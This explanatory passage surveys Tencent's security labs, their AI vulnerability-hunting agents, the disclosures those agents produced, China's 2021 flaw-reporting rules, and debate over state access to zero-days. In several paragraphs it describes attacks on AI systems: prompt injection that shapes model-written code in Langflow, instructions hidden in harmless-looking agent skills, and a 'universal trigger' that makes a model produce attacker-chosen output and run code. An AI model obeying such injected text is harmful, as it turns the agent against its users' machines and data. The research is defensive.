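The lab published the results shortly after the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days. The bot found far fewer, but the lab argued that choosing important targets and checking each finding matter more than the count. The 18 OpenClaw flaws, for example, came from a continuous search around one type of protection. The lab also credits much of the bot's progress to its harness, the software that gives the agents tools and divides work among them. The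 first version ran a single agent, while version 4.0 coordinates several.

The bot also completed 102 of the 104 tasks in the XBOW benchmark, a set of hacking exercises on web applications. The lab claims this beats Shannon, a popular open-source rival. The score shows that the bot can handle common kinds of flaw, but because every exercise contains a flaw, it does not measure how often the bot would report one in a system that has none. The lab says the bot has found many real vulnerabilities in Tencent's own business systems, but gives no number.

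The critical flaw in Langflow, CVE-2026-33873, shows why code written by a model is a new kind of risk. In most programs, developers write the code in advance and users supply only data, but a Langflow user could shape the code itself by influencing the model.

Many programs filter their input for dangerous commands, but these filters may miss a dangerous request written in everyday language, because the command appears only after the model writes it. With prompt injection, the request may come from someone other than the user. Developers can reduce the danger by treating a model's code as untrusted and running it in a sandbox, an isolated space with no access to the server's files or passwords. In its internal exercises, the lab found agents that could run code without a sandbox.

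### Corvus AI and the Linux kernel

In August 2026 the lab disclosed another Linux flaw and credited a different system, Corvus AI, with finding it. The flaw, CVE-2026-64564, was in the kernel's support for SCTP, a network protocol that lets one connection use several addresses. The kernel could delete its record of an address and later use the deleted record. An ordinary user could exploit this to take full control of a computer. In six of eight attempts, the researchers also broke out of a container, an isolated environment that many companies use to run programs on shared servers.

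The mistake had been in Linux for 18 years. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SCTPhantom* (2026), the researchers identified it on 12 July and reported it privately the same day with a tested fix. The fix, which stops the kernel from deleting a record it still needs, was added to the Linux networking code on 24 July, and the public CVE announcement followed on 4 August. Administrators can get the fix by installing their supplier's update.

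The researchers planned which parts of the protocol to examine, and Corvus AI split the plan into smaller tasks, ran tests and recorded what failed. In the public disclosure, Fourie Zhang (2026) writes that Corvus AI "assisted" with analysing the code, reproducing the flaw, developing the attack and testing it on different systems. Tencent Zhuque Lab makes the stronger claim that Corvus AI "found" Vghost, a second Linux flaw that also gives a user extra powers.

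It is unclear whether Corvus AI is a successor to the Blue Army Bot, a specialised version of it or a separate project. Both use several agents and have found flaws in the Linux kernel, but the lab describes Corvus AI as a system for operating-system research, while the bot also attacks business systems. The SCTPhantom article does not mention the bot and credits Corvus AI to "TencentOS Security Team (Tencent Zhuque Lab)". TencentOS is Tencent's own version of Linux.

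### The Detection Assistant

The Zhuque AI Detection Assistant estimates whether a person or an AI produced a text or image. The lab's profile on Product Hunt, a site for new products, also lists video and includes journalists, security experts and teachers among the intended users. Teachers most need to know the false-positive rate, the share of human work that the tool wrongly labels as AI-generated, because a mistake could lead to an unfair accusation. The lab's website describes the tool as accurate but doesn't give this rate.

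## How does it relate to Keen Lab, Xuanwu Lab, Blade Team and Yunding Lab?

Zhuque Lab is most closely related to Blade Team, because both belong to the Security Platform Department. Keen, Xuanwu and Yunding probably belong to a separate business that sells security to Tencent's customers. But Xuanwu's current work is the most similar to Zhuque's, since both labs study AI agents and use AI to find software flaws.

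### What "Tencent Security" means

The name "Tencent Security" can mean either the business that sells security products or all of the company's security teams. Huanqiu's *CSS聚焦新基建 腾讯发布云原生安全体系 助力客户备战云上“主战场* (2020) uses the narrower meaning, describing the business launching a set of cloud defences for customers at an event with the head of Tencent's Cloud and Smart Industries Group. Huanqiu's *腾讯安全玄武实验室揭秘 JTAG 调试新内容* (2018) uses the broader one. It presents talks by Xuanwu and Blade researchers at CanSecWest in March 2018 as the work of Tencent Security, but places Blade in the Security Platform Department.

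Tencent Keen Security Lab describes itself as one of the "constituent parts of Tencent Security", and Xuanwu and Yunding have both used "Tencent Security" in their names. This wording and Yunding's cloud work are consistent with the labs being part of the customer business, but the labs could also be using "Tencent Security" in its broad sense. None of the three has clearly stated which unit manages it.

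*From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024), a study of Chinese hacking for the Swiss university ETH Zurich, instead puts all of Tencent's vulnerability researchers in the Tencent United Security Laboratory. This laboratory was set up in Shenzhen in 2016 as the research division of Tencent Security. Tencent had two web pages listing seven labs each, but only four labs were on both, so Benincasa estimated that seven to ten were active. The labs listed include Zhuque but not Blade.

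Zhuque's own account of its parent department is better evidence than an outsider's reading of a list. The United Laboratory may be a shared label for labs in different departments. Tencent Cloud's *Security Expert Service* also makes the division between the two sides of the company less clear, because it offers customers simulated attacks by experts from "Tencent's seven security labs" without naming the seven.

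### Where the four labs came from

Keen Lab grew out of Keen Team, a Shanghai group led by Wang Qi, a former technical leader at Microsoft's security response centre in China. The group became known at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays entrants who use zero-days to break into fully updated products. It broke into Apple's iPhone software in 2013 and the Safari browser and Adobe Flash in 2014. In 2015 it competed alongside Tencent's PC Manager team, and the two then merged. Tencent Keen Security Lab gives January 2016 as its founding date. That year its Sniper team won Pwn2Own's overall title, "Master of Pwn", and $142,500.

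Keen also studies cars. BMW gave it a research award in 2018, and it later spent eight months examining Mercedes-Benz's code. According to Benincasa, the resulting May 2021 report revealed several major flaws, including four that an attacker could use to run code remotely.

Xuanwu Lab, founded in 2014, was Tencent's first security research lab. It specialises in finding vulnerabilities, especially in web applications and mobile devices, and between 2017 and 2020 it reported more zero-days to Microsoft and Apple than any other Tencent lab. It has also worked on hardware, and in July 2020 it warned that an attacker could tamper with some fast chargers to make them supply too much voltage and burn out the device plugged into them, a problem it named BadPower.

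Blade Team was working on AI before Zhuque existed. In December 2017 it reported a flaw in Google's TensorFlow (Dou, 2017, *Tencent Security Squad Finds Flaw in Google's AI Platform*). An attacker could take control of an application built with the faulty code, steal the developers' work or invade users' privacy.

Tencent credits Bo Zhang with finding four of the six TensorFlow flaws from June 2018. A speaker page from Black Hat, a security conference, lists Zhang as Blade's technical leader in 2021, so at least those four probably came from Blade. Zhang also helped build and run Tencent's intrusion detection system, which fits Blade's place in a department that protects the company.

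Blade's other well-known result is Magellan, a group of flaws it found in 2018 in SQLite, a small database built into many programs. SecurityWeek's *Code Execution Flaw in SQLite Affects Chrome, Other Software* warned that they could let an attacker run code remotely, steal information or crash a program. Red Hat's *Multiple remote code execution flaws in sqlite (Magellan)* described a narrower danger, because an attacker first had to send their own commands to the database, which most applications allow only administrators to do. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, was an exception because websites could send such commands through a feature called WebSQL. Chromium 71 fixed the problem.

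Yunding Lab specialises in cloud security. In October 2020 it published a list of nine trends for the coming year, according to He (2020), in *Tencent lab publishes report on cloud security*. The lab expected companies to organise their defences around data instead of networks. It also highlighted the need for applications to prove their identity to one another, when previously only people had to identify themselves to machines. These forecasts reveal less about Yunding's technical ability than the discovery of a security flaw would.

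| Lab | Parent unit | Founded | Speciality | AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuque | Security Platform Department | 2019 | AI security and red teaming | A.I.G, Blue Army Bot, tests of agents |
| Blade | Security Platform Department | By 2017 | Connected devices, mobile, cloud and AI | TensorFlow flaws in 2017 and 2018; current work unconfirmed |
| Xuanwu | Probably the customer business | 2014 | Finding vulnerabilities, web and mobile security | Atuin AI, security of agents |
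| Keen | Probably the customer business | 2016 | Cars, phones, browsers and connected devices | Unconfirmed |
| Yunding | Probably the customer business | Unconfirmed; active by 2020 | Cloud security | Unconfirmed |

Blade and Zhuque may also be linked through one person. Yang Yong headed Blade in 2017, and Yong Yang, the current head of the Security Platform Department, started A.I.G. They are probably the same person, with the name order reversed. If so, someone who had led Blade's early work on AI also started Zhuque's best-known project, but this would not show that Zhuque grew out of Blade.

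Xuanwu was active in 2026, with new research in January and February. The evidence for the other three is older. Benincasa still listed Keen and Yunding in 2024, and Blade's technical leader was on the Black Hat programme in 2021, but it is unclear whether any of the three was still working under the same name in 2026.

It is also unclear whether Tencent has reorganised the labs. On 1 August 2025, a Xuanwu Lab researcher signed a post as a member of "Tencent Security Xuanwu Lab". A post five days later used "Tencent Xuanwu Lab", as did later posts. Xuanwu may have moved to another part of the company, or Tencent may have changed only its branding.

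### Do the labs duplicate each other's work?

Xuanwu and Zhuque have both built AI systems that look for vulnerabilities. Xuanwu's system, Atuin, began as a platform the lab developed with a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The platform used automated analysis to collect information about flaws and risks from software suppliers. In August 2025, Atuin found a high-severity flaw in gnark, a library for zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Xuanwu then reproduced the flaw with researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

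Tencent Xuanwu Lab has since tested Atuin AI on CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce known flaws in real software. Using GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, Atuin AI solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0%) with one attempt at each. Zhipu had reported 68.7% for the same model in Claude Code, a general programming tool. Xuanwu attributes the 15.3-percentage-point gap to the design of the system around the model, including its security skills and how it controls each step of the work.

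The gap supports that explanation, but the two companies ran their tests separately and may have allowed different amounts of time or computing power. Zhuque makes much the same argument about its Blue Army Bot, but the bot's XBOW score does not show which system is better, because the two benchmarks use different kinds of tasks.

The two labs also study similar attacks on AI agents, though usually from different angles. In January 2026 Tencent Zhuque Lab described how an attacker could hide instructions or malicious code in a harmless-looking skill, such as a calculator or a GIF maker, and gave advice that helps users who are about to install one. The following month, Xuanwu wrote about "ghost dependencies", the risk that a coding agent makes insecure choices about the software a project relies on. This can happen even if the user hasn't installed any skills.

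Xuanwu and Zhuque have also both studied prompt injection. In August 2025 Xuanwu presented a "universal trigger", text that makes a model produce any output the attacker specifies, regardless of the surrounding task. An attacker could use it to make an agent run code on the victim's computer. Zhuque later tested DeepSeek Harness with many ordinary injections and measured how often they worked. A developer would want both results to judge how much control a skilled attacker could gain and roughly how often simpler attempts succeed.

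Zhuque shares even red teaming with Xuanwu. In January 2024, Xuanwu wrote that its combined attack, defence and AI team had helped Tencent finish in the top three several times in national attack-and-defence exercises. Xuanwu began studying AI for security work before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Both labs also look for flaws in AI software. Xuanwu found a flaw in ComfyUI-Manager, an add-on for a visual AI tool, that let an attacker break into the system without an account.

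The labs therefore seem to overlap more in their tools and broad subjects than in their individual findings. They repeat some engineering work, but two teams searching independently may also find different flaws. It is not known whether Tencent planned this overlap.

Zhuque has no known joint research project with any of the four labs. It worked on AISecMatrix with Tencent AI Lab and on SkillTrustBench with a university group in Shenzhen. Xuanwu has worked with Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The clearest shared venue for Tencent's security researchers was GeekPwn, a contest Keen Team founded in 2014. A Xuanwu researcher spoke there in 2017, and Yunding released its cloud report there in 2020.

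### The 2021 rules on reporting flaws

All of these labs work under China's Regulations on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, which took effect on 1 September 2021. The rules apply to suppliers of hardware and software in China, to organisations that run networks there, and to anyone there who finds, collects or publishes vulnerabilities.

A supplier that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Tencent therefore has two days to report a flaw in WeChat, no matter who found it. The deadline does not apply when Zhuque finds a flaw in NVIDIA's software, because Tencent does not supply that software. The rules encourage researchers to report such flaws to state databases but do not require it.

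Researchers still generally cannot publish a flaw in another company's product before the supplier has a fix, and they cannot give undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the supplier. Zhuque can report a Chrome flaw to Google, for example, but it could not show the same undisclosed flaw to a foreign contest organiser. A private report may also reach the ministry indirectly. If the foreign supplier sells the product in China and the rules apply to it, it has two days after receiving the report to tell the ministry about the flaw.

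### State access and public disclosure

Western analysts worry that Chinese intelligence agencies can exploit software flaws before anyone fixes them. Benincasa argues that China's system gives security agencies "exclusive access" to zero-days found by the country's best civilian hackers. Tencent is a top-tier "technical support unit" for a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The government ranks these units by how many flaws they submit, so Tencent has presumably submitted many. China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law also requires Tencent to help the security agencies.

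The best-documented warning concerns another company, the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360. Its researchers discovered a critical flaw, which a hacking group that had worked for the ministry used in 2018, a month before the flaw was publicly disclosed. The hackers may have learned of it from Qihoo's report, but the timing alone does not prove this.

Hacking contests are a more direct concern for Tencent. In 2018, China barred its researchers from foreign contests such as Pwn2Own and started its own, the Tianfu Cup. Teams that included Tencent researchers came second and third in the first year, and Benincasa links them to Xuanwu and probably Keen. Benincasa also thinks it highly likely that flaws shown at the Tianfu Cup reach the Ministry of State Security. Outsiders have little chance to check this. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs Pwn2Own, told Insurance Journal (2025)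 that they see the flaws only when someone uses them against a real target.

Even a small number of flaws can matter a great deal. *From World Champions to State Assets* (Benincasa, 2024) argues that China relies on a fairly small group of elite civilian hackers to find important American weaknesses. A few researchers at a company like Tencent could therefore make a difference, whether they help fix flaws or the state uses what they find.

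The labs' public disclosures are the main counter-evidence. Tencent's list of flaws reported to other companies covers 2009 to 2022 and includes products from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Adobe. Until at least 2020, Tencent was the second-largest Chinese contributor of zero-days to American bug bounty programmes, behind Qihoo 360. Tencent Zhuque Lab writes that it has helped NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft fix critical flaws and that suppliers have publicly thanked it. Once users install a supplier's fix, the flaw loses most of its value to a spy. This record is hard to reconcile with "exclusive access", at least for the flaws that Tencent reports.

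A lab that discloses a flaw to the supplier could also tell the state. Disclosure also takes time. Zhuque reported SCTPhantom privately 23 days before the public announcement. There is no evidence that Zhuque gave the flaw to an intelligence agency or that anyone used it during those 23 days.

After 2020, Tencent reported fewer flaws to Google and Microsoft. Benincasa suggests that Chinese researchers may have become afraid to report flaws to foreign companies after the government punished one such disclosure, of a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software. He also thinks the restrictions on Chinese researchers make everyone less safe. In 2022 and 2023, nobody at Pwn2Own tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel, possibly because the Chinese teams that used to attack such phones were absent. Zhuque has partly gone against this trend by reporting flaws in NVIDIA's software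 in 2024 and in Linux in 2026.
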